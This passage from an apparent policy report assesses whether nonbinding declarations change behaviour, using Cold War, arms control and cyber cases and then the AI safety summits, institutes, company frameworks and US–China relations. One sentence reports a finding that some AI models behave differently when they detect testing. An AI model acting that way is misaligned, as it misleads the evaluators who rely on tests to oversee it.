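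The obvious rival explanation is Mikhail Gorbachev. He took over a failing economy in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, and did not send troops to save the Eastern European governments in 1989. Bloed (2023), in a review of Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, thinks the influence of human rights organisations should not be underestimated, but that it was one factor among several. He also writes that the monitoring groups strongly influenced Western governments because they had information about abuses in the East.

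There is good evidence that the Helsinki Final Act changed what dissidents and Western diplomats did, since new organisations formed within two years and quoted it. The evidence that it changed Soviet policy is much weaker. For about a decade the government mostly responded to its critics by arresting them, and the large improvements came under a new leader and then a new political system. Risse and Börzel found the same pattern in most of their human rights cases.

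### Britain and cluster munitions

Britain's change of policy on cluster munitions was faster and easier to trace. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first and later kill civilians. Britain used them in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, but in February 2007 it joined 45 other states in the Oslo Declaration, a nonbinding promise to conclude by the end of 2008 a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

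Although the deadline was precise, the standard was vague, and British officials first tried to take advantage of that. In March 2007 the government withdrew its older "dumb" cluster munitions but kept two newer types, including an artillery shell whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode. Campaigners and explosives experts then examined how the same kind of bomblet had performed in Lebanon in 2006 and found that roughly one in ten had failed, far more than the weapon's defenders claimed. Britain had agreed that the test was unacceptable harm, so it could not easily dismiss this finding. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. It finished destroying the stockpile in 2013.

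In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, the political scientist Margarita Petrova (2016) describes two processes that turned Britain from a spoiler into a champion of the ban on cluster munitions. One was rhetorical entrapment, in which each concession made the next refusal harder to defend. The other was normative enticement, in which a government moves towards a norm because it wants credit for leading, and not only to avoid shame.

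The Ministry of Defence was still defending the newer cluster munitions months before Brown gave them up, which makes this the clearest of the cases in which a government abandoned something it had meant to keep. The weapons may have lost much of their value to Britain by then, and several retired commanders publicly supported a ban. The treaty also let its members go on fighting alongside allies that still used cluster munitions, so Britain did not have to choose between the ban and its alliance with the United States. These circumstances made the ban easier to accept, but they do not explain why Britain changed its position when it did.

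However, Britain was not facing an enemy against whom it thought it needed these weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Lithuania did, but it withdrew in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack and had come to see the weapons as necessary for its defence. A binding treaty did not restrain Lithuania, so a nonbinding declaration would hardly have done better.

### The Obama–Xi pledge on commercial hacking

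On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking or knowingly support such theft. This is the nearest precedent for a promise between the United States and China about AI. The version of the agreement published by China Daily (2015) covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not prohibit hacking for military or political intelligence.

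By its own account, the United States did not have to change its behavior to keep the promise, while China potentially had to change a great deal. In The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that his government did not do this kind of spying. He also kept sanctions available and told reporters that the question was now "are words followed by actions?"

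There is an unusually good measurement of what followed. The security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, 182 of them on the networks of American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the counts for three months:

| Month | Break-ins that FireEye counted |
|---|---|
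| April 2014 | more than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 |

*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, reported that such espionage had fallen by 90 per cent in two years and cited security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge. In the same week, Segal (2016) objected in *Cyber Week in Review* that the figures did not prove the agreement was working.

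Segal was right about the dates. Nearly half of the fall in the monthly count had happened by July 2015, two months before the pledge. The later fall was proportionally steeper, but part of it also came before the two presidents met. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) noted a drop before Xi's visit and suggested that China may have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye's analysts preferred three other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends, which would have discouraged freelance hacking. Public reports from 2013 onwards had exposed Chinese units by name. The United States had also begun to act against hackers, indicting five Chinese officers in May 2014 and authorising sanctions in April 2015. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would significantly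 strain the relationship if the problem continued. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, also brought up the 2014 indictments when he discussed the decline.

The pledge and the threat of sanctions came in the same month, so the counts cannot separate their effects. The counts also cover only what FireEye could see, mainly through its customers and its own products, so they would fall even if hackers had only become better at avoiding detection.

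FireEye's evidence also shows how hard it was to establish a breach. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One of them entered an American technology company and gathered data on navigation software, apparently to copy it. That software could help a Chinese company or the Chinese navy, and only helping a company would break the pledge. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same degree. Nobody had the job of checking whether the theft had stopped. The two governments set up a dialogue that was to meet twice a year, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, its task was to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations.

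In December 2018 the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted China's 2015 promise and said the alleged hacking violated it. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking also broke commitments China had made to Britain and the G20 that year, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). No court has tried the two men. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged* dates their campaign from about 2006 to 2018. If that is correct, at least one important group kept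 hacking after China made the pledge.

American pressure probably started a Chinese retreat, and the pledge gave Beijing a dignified way to continue it for a while. The pledge was still useful in 2018, because two governments could quote it when they accused China, but the accusation produced no visible concession.

### The moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that endangers everyone else's satellites. China's test in January 2007 produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit eighteen years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests and invited other countries to make the same promise.

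The promise is clear because it names one act, and a country that breaks it creates a cloud of fragments that others can track. It also attracted wide support. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding (Arms Control Association, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). By October 2023, 37 states had made the promise themselves, according to Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023).

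The list of supporters is less impressive given that only four countries have carried out such a test. Of those four, only the United States had made the pledge when Sooi wrote. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The other 36 countries that had made the pledge had never shown they could carry out such a test.

Even the American pledge on anti-satellite testing changed little. It stated a policy that had been implicit since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). Breaking Defense (2025) traces presidential limits on the use of anti-satellite weapons to at least the Clinton administration, although Washington loosened some of its rules on these weapons in 2025. The title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military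 Benefits* gives another reason why the United States gave up little by making the pledge. The pledge is a nearly pure example of the selection problem, in which states promise what they already meant to do.

The states that stayed out gave reasons that also come up in AI diplomacy. Some wanted a legally binding treaty first. Some objected that the resolution was too narrow because it covers one kind of test and does not restrict the weapons themselves. Others distrusted a proposal from a country that had already tested such weapons itself. Sooi interviewed representatives of eight states, including Russia and China but none that abstained, and received written answers from Nigeria. Sooi found that in some cases geopolitics mattered more than the content of the resolution.

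Governments apparently treat a promise in their own name as more serious than a vote for a principle. Far more of them voted for the resolution than made the pledge, and six months after the vote, advocates were still trying to persuade more countries to make it, SpaceNews reported. Sooi found that some developing countries held back because they lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what a commitment would involve, which suggests that they did not see the pledge as empty.

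By 2026, thirteen countries were developing ways to attack satellites, but militaries had used only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, in active conflicts, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). The moratorium may have contributed to this restraint, but an attacker with its own satellites has good reason to avoid creating debris anyway. The foundation also examined reports that China may have a new missile of the kind used in destructive tests.

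### What statistics and experiments add

Case studies cannot show how often promises work, because the cases scholars choose to write about are rarely typical. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) looked for the general pattern in about 150 countries between 1976 and 1999. They used annual ratings of how much each government tortured, killed or imprisoned people for political reasons, and tested whether governments that had ratified more of the main UN human rights treaties had better ratings, after controlling for factors such as democracy, wealth and war.

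Ratification did not predict better treatment, and in some of the study's analyses it was associated with worse treatment. Treatment did improve where more citizens belonged to international organisations, the study's measure of links to civil society abroad.

The fact that these treaties are legally binding does not mean that nonbinding declarations do worse. A human rights treaty usually has no more power to punish a government than a declaration does, and both depend on others to protest breaches. The study suggests that a government's links to outside critics may matter more than the legal status of what it signed. It cannot fully rule out that countries with many such links were already improving for other reasons.

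Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether foreign criticism changes public support for keeping international commitments. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but it does not legally oblige a country to reach the emissions target it sets for itself, so enforcement depends largely on embarrassment. In survey experiments on national samples of Americans, Tingley and Tomz varied how far the United States had kept its commitments and whether foreign countries criticised it, then measured support for compliance. Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, differences between the groups show the effect of the criticism itself.

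Foreign criticism increased support for keeping the commitments. It worked better when the country had partly complied than when it had kept none or all of its promises. A government that had partly complied could weaken the criticism by answering it. Democrats responded more than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

Survey respondents gave these opinions soon after reading a short text, and a president can ignore public opinion on a subject that few voters rank first. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again under Donald Trump's second administration, despite heavy foreign criticism of both withdrawals. That fits the difference between the parties, since a president whose own voters are the least receptive to foreign shaming has little to fear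 from it.

### Whether the phrase "global public good" raised money or compliance

COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of the phrase "global public good", because leaders used it before they had to divide up the doses. In May 2020 Emmanuel Macron, Angela Merkel and other European leaders wrote that a vaccine made for the whole world would be a unique global public good. Xi Jinping told the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, that Chinese vaccines would become a global public good. The next day the Assembly adopted a resolution that recognised extensive immunisation against COVID-19 as "a global public good for health".

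The resolution was careful to call immunisation, rather than the vaccine itself, a public good. Immunisation protects people who have not had the vaccine, at least where it reduces transmission, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit. A dose of vaccine is a private good, because one person's injection leaves one fewer for everybody else. Governments could sincerely support the public good while outbidding each other for the private one, and rich governments did. In January 2021 the organisation's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered just 25 doses.

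By the middle of 2021, COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, had received pledges of nearly $10 billion for poorer countries. But it is hard to find a contribution that depended on the phrase "global public good". Donors made the pledges at fundraising conferences with stated targets, and many of them had funded childhood vaccines through the same channels for twenty years. They also had selfish reasons to want the pandemic over. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its first billion until January 2022, partly because India, its main supplier, stopped exports during its own epidemic.

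The phrase did even less for compliance, and whether a government had called vaccines a public good was evidently a poor guide to how it would act. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Supporters tried to hold governments to their words, arguing that if vaccines were a global public good, companies should not be able to keep others from making them. The European Union, whose leaders had used the phrase most prominently, resisted. The United States had been much cooler towards such language in 2020, but under a new president it supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. The organisation's members agreed on a much narrower version in June 2022, when doses were no longer scarce.

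Economists use the climate as their standard example of a global public good, but the main climate finance pledge did not rely on that phrase. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, rich countries adopted a nonbinding goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, which tracks this finance for its mostly rich members, recorded $52 billion in 2013, $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022.

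The goal was met two years late, and critics such as Oxfam object that much of the total consists of loans counted at face value and aid that governments relabelled. Some of the increase would have happened without the goal. But it gave developing countries a figure and a date, and they raised the shortfall at successive climate summits until donors met the goal. The phrase "global public good" sets no figure or date, so nobody can use it to show that a donor has fallen short.

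### How the cases compare

The ratings below are judgements, and the cost is the cost to the governments whose conduct the promise was meant to change.

| Case | Clear standard? | Visible breach? | Audience able to press the government? | Cost of compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act | Partly; nonintervention pulled the other way | Yes, once monitors reported it | Strong abroad, suppressed at home | Very high | New monitoring groups; repression for a decade, then change under a new leader |
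| Cluster munitions (Britain) | Vague at first, then sharpened by evidence | Yes | Strong: campaigners, parliament, other states | Moderate | Britain destroyed weapons it had meant to keep |
| Obama–Xi pledge | Fairly clear, except for intent | Poor; attribution is difficult | Weak in China; American sanctions mattered more | High for China | A fall that began earlier; later charges of breach |
| Anti-satellite tests | Very clear | Very good | Moderate | Low for those that pledged, higher for those that refused | Many pledges; three of the four testing states stayed out |
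| COVID-19 vaccines as a public good | No | Hoarding was visible, but broke no specific promise | Strong, but mostly in poorer countries | High during the shortage | Some money; rich countries served themselves first |
| Climate finance goal | Yes, though the accounting was loose | Yes, after a delay | Strong: developing countries at annual summits | Moderate | More money, two years late |

The anti-satellite pledge has the clearest text of the six, and breaches of it would be the easiest to see, but that was not enough to win over Russia, China or India. The Moscow group had an audience, which was not enough either. Cluster munitions and climate finance did better because they combined a standard that critics could measure governments against, people who kept measuring, and demands that governments could meet. Both also had a deadline that forced the argument to a conclusion.

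The effect of nonbinding declarations seems to depend most on how much governments had to give up to comply. When they had to give up little, they signed readily and changed little. When compliance threatened a regime's survival or an advantage over a rival, governments refused to sign, broke their commitments, or complied only under other pressure. Declarations had their clearest effect between these extremes, on governments that were reluctant to comply but did not feel threatened by it.

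The cyber pledge is the only one of the six in which a great power may have given up an advantage over its main rival. That power was under threat of sanctions when it made the pledge, and its hacking had already begun to decline. If the American charges are correct, one of its hacking groups never stopped.

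## What governments built after the declarations

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a public institute to test frontier AI. Bodies that governments set up later to carry out a promise in one of the declarations are more likely to be results of the declarations.

### Safety institutes and their network

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded with £100 million in April 2023, before announcing the summit. The Biden administration announced the American institute on the summit's first day. Two days earlier, an executive order on AI had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would house the institute, to write guidelines for testing. Congress then set aside up to $10 million for the institute's first year. The summit may have sped up the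 British decision and given the Americans an occasion for their announcement, but both governments would almost certainly have founded something similar without the Bletchley Declaration.

Neither institute could compel a company to submit a model. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic later that year.

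The summits probably mattered more to the countries that came next. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up institutes in 2024, and *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the network's agencies as having followed the Bletchley summit. This looks like the imitation that Finnemore and Sikkink expect once a norm starts to spread. But these governments also had a working British institute to copy, and might have done so even if nobody had signed a declaration.

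The international network of institutes has a much clearer origin. Leaders in Seoul had listed steps towards joint safety research that they "may" take. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and founded the network. Its founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), presents the network as building on the Seoul leaders' statement of intent. Still, signing the leaders' declaration did not determine membership. Kenya joined without signing it, while Germany and Italy signed it but have no seats of their own. China is not a member.

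All three bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. In June, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a December meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

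The work continued after the change of names. Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, as described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities, so that a weak result reflects the model and not a careless test. Any evaluator can use it, so it is a small public good. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or rig a later test.

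The United States is still a member, and CAISI has expanded its testing. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. A month later Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. The administration rejects global governance of AI but evidently has its own reasons for wanting to know what the models can do, so the continued testing is poor evidence that the declarations still have an effect.

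France tried to take cooperation further in the autumn of 2026 by asking the other G7 countries to form a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French senate that the United States had refused to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), relaying Politico Europe, adds that a White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried about bureaucracy. France intends to try again in December. The United States has more to lose from sharing incidents than from sharing methods, because most of the incidents would involve American companies.

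### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most direct result of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government, the report was announced there, an interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and states at Seoul resolved to support future editions. The first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio led 96 experts on it, with nominations from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded.

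The summit made it possible to form a panel with nominees from both the US and Chinese governments, which scientists could not have done on their own. They could have reviewed the evidence without a summit, and many had proposed an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. British funding kept the project going.

The United States did not back the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Bengio confirmed this and said American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The number of countries making nominations fell from 30 to 29. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, gave no explanation. The administration may have disliked the contents, or it may have been leaving international projects, as it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

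Backing the report would have committed the United States to very little. The panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state on the opening pages that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy. The report was published without US backing, and all countries, including the United States, can still use its evidence.

The 2026 edition found that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good result in an institute's tests may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in use.

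The Singapore Consensus started from the first edition of the Safety Report, which is its only link to the declarations. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit had moved away from frontier risk, Singapore's government convened more than a hundred researchers and officials from eleven countries, including the United States and China. They sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They argued that rivals could share some of this work out of self-interest, much as competing aircraft manufacturers exchange safety information. That is a useful answer to governments that see all AI research as part of a race, but the Consensus is a research agenda and doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the research.

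### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The panel had all forty members by February 2026, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN's advisory body had proposed similar bodies before the Compact but had no power to create them.

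Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate. In its first report, the panel argued that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence on AI is clear. According to Tanner and colleagues, it also reported that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the panel's work, and they left out military AI, as Mila notes. Military AI is also the main gap in the UN declarations.

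All 193 member states had a seat in Geneva. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. It took part even though her superior, Michael Kratsios, had named the Dialogue five months earlier as one of the forums that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

Safety was only one of four themes at the meeting. The others were AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. Governments had put capacity-building ahead of safety in the consultations beforehand. Because they also decide what the UN funds, the Dialogue is more likely to produce training programmes than limits on frontier models.

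The Dialogue may not have time to produce much of either, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting of policy specialists at which some saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The UN had promised only to hold meetings and write reports, and it has done so.

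### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most demanding promise to come out of the summits. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined later, and the British government was still adding names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 7 February 2025.

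Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not do so, it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments had not promised any comparable restraint.

Three of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already published safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The Seoul commitments drew on these three frameworks, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains.

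The other thirteen companies are a better test of whether the Seoul promise had an effect. By early 2025, seven of them had published a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, whose version was a draft. This count comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. All the frameworks except Naver's came out in the first ten days of February, as the deadline arrived. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but it is hard to explain six frameworks in ten days without the Seoul promise.

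The remaining six had not done what they promised. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices, while Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. Companies that missed the deadline faced little pressure to catch up. By December 2025 the only addition to METR's list was Nvidia, a later signatory, bringing the total to twelve frameworks from twenty companies. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

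Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories after the deadline and found that ten had not fully kept it. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies failed. According to ITU's summary of the same tracker, six companies complied fully, four complied partly and six fell short.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. These standards are demanding for a young industry, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion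 would score 54 per cent, so inexperience explains only part of the low scores.

Stelling and colleagues' findings on wording are more worrying than the scores. Companies often attached phrases such as "as appropriate" to important steps, including a pause in development. The governments at Bletchley had used the same phrase to give themselves discretion. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, others may lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks in revisions without explaining why.

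These assessments covered documents, and companies' practice is harder to judge. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with earlier American pledges and recommends that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they keep each promise.

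By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped the central promise, to pause if their systems approached a danger threshold, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk. Several of the seven reviewers share the institute's concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Signing in Seoul was a poor predictor of a company's grade. Of the three companies that failed in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI and Mistral had signed and DeepSeek had not. Mistral objected that the institute's method penalises open models.

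### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians pressed Google to keep the commitments it had made in Seoul. The Seoul signatories had promised to "publicly report" their systems' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, it published a short report 22 days later and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

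The parliamentarians called this a "failure to honour" the commitment in a letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had tested.

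Google maintained that it was keeping its promises, which it could do because the commitment set no date for reporting. In April it had described the release as experimental, although hundreds of millions of people could already use the model for free. The letter argued, in effect, that a company cannot escape a safety promise by relabelling its product. Schimmelfennig found this kind of argument effective in the enlargement of the European Union.

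They did get a small concession. Google, which had not answered an earlier press question about government testing, told TIME that it had given the model to the British institute and named three other testers. It said the institute had received the model only after the public release. So almost two years after Bletchley, British officials still could not count on testing a leading model before the public got it.

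Google did not agree to a timetable, and the parliamentarians had no way to pressure it further. Ministers had discussed requiring companies to share their safety tests but had delayed legislation, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration. Critics can use a company's voluntary promise to get information from the company, but getting it to change its release schedule is likely to take a clearer promise or a law.

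### From promises to law

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models. Work on these rules began before the Bletchley summit. The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the Act in December, a month after the summit.

The EU would have passed its AI Act without the nonbinding Bletchley Declaration, but a phrase from the declaration entered the Act within months. The Act's recitals are introductory passages that explain its purpose, and one of them lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which appears word for word in the declaration. A recital creates no duties of its own, but courts and officials use it to interpret the articles that do, in this case the ones on systemic risk.

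The Seoul frameworks also gained legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

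In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, a California state senator introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to adopt a written safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September. By the time SB 53 passed, safety frameworks were common practice among the large American developers, which made the duty to publish one easier to accept.

Bletchley is also linked to California law through the International AI Safety Report. According to Tanner and colleagues, SB 53's incident-reporting provisions draw partly on that report. They add that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, so New York's connection to the summits is even less direct.

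Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to write frameworks too vague for anyone to prove a breach. The European approach is less exposed to this risk because its code sets minimum criteria for what a framework must contain.

California and New York have passed laws for frontier developers, though neither state signed a declaration. Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, but still has no comparable law. If the declarations had led governments to regulate, the hosts should have been among the first.

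### Grades and causal links

The table uses the four grades of changed behaviour, from words repeated to restraint towards rivals. The ratings of the causal links are judgements.

| What followed | Grade | Would it have happened without a declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Institutions founded | Almost certainly; both governments had begun the work |
| Network of institutes | Institutions founded | Probably not in this form; its founding text cites Seoul |
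| International AI Safety Report | Institutions founded | Probably not with nominees from rival governments |
| Singapore Consensus | Words repeated | Possibly; the only link is through the Safety Report |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Institutions founded | Probably not; the Compact promised both |
| Company safety frameworks | Closest to institutions founded, but companies bear the cost | Yes for three companies; probably not by February 2025 for six others |
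| EU rules for general-purpose models | Rules imposed at home | Yes, though with slightly different wording |
| California's SB 53 | Rules imposed at home | Probably, since an earlier bill preceded Seoul |

The declarations are linked most strongly to the less demanding measures and most weakly to the laws. This is partly because no country can create a UN panel alone, so some declaration or resolution will always come first, whereas a parliament can regulate its own companies at any time. The company frameworks are better evidence of the declarations' influence, because each company could have written one at any time, and six waited until the week they were due.

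## Whether the United States and China restrained themselves

The most demanding of the four grades of changed behaviour is holding back against a rival, and nothing that governments built after the summits required it. Restraint by the United States and China would matter most, because nearly all the leading frontier developers are American or Chinese. Both countries agreed at Bletchley that the risks of frontier AI are international, and their officials have since discussed those risks face to face. If the declarations influence rivals, one of the two should at some point have given up an advantage over the other because it regarded the danger as shared.

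### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides published no joint statement. They did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

Biden and Xi Jinping got further on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Common Security 2022*, a report by peace groups, had similarly called on states to prohibit automated command of nuclear weapons.

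The United States did not have to change anything to honour the statement. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, it had already promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match that promise. China had not made the promise publicly before, so it gave up some ambiguity. But there is no public sign that Beijing had planned to let a machine decide to launch its missiles, and a leader as powerful as Xi has his own reasons to keep that decision for himself.

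The statement also left out most of the ways in which AI could affect a nuclear war. A president might keep the final say but have only a few minutes to question a computer's warning that enemy missiles were on their way. Limiting AI in early warning systems would have required both armed forces to give something up, and Biden and Xi did not agree to do so. Their agreement was still useful as reassurance, since each country has reason to fear an automated launch by the other, but it didn't require either country to give up an advantage.

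### Chip controls

Computer chips are a better measure of restraint, because the United States has an advantage in them that it can keep or give up. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The table lists later changes alongside what the two governments were saying about shared risk at the time.

| Date | Words about shared risk | Controls on chips and materials |
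|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Both countries agree to the Bletchley Declaration | Washington tightens its chip controls two weeks before the summit |
| November–December 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use | Washington tightens them again two weeks later, and China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April–December 2025 | Washington has dropped most such language | Washington stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows them, then agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 |
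| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | The H200 stays on sale to China under licence |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss military AI and "joint guardrails" | Washington restricts Chinese access to chips in other countries' data centres |

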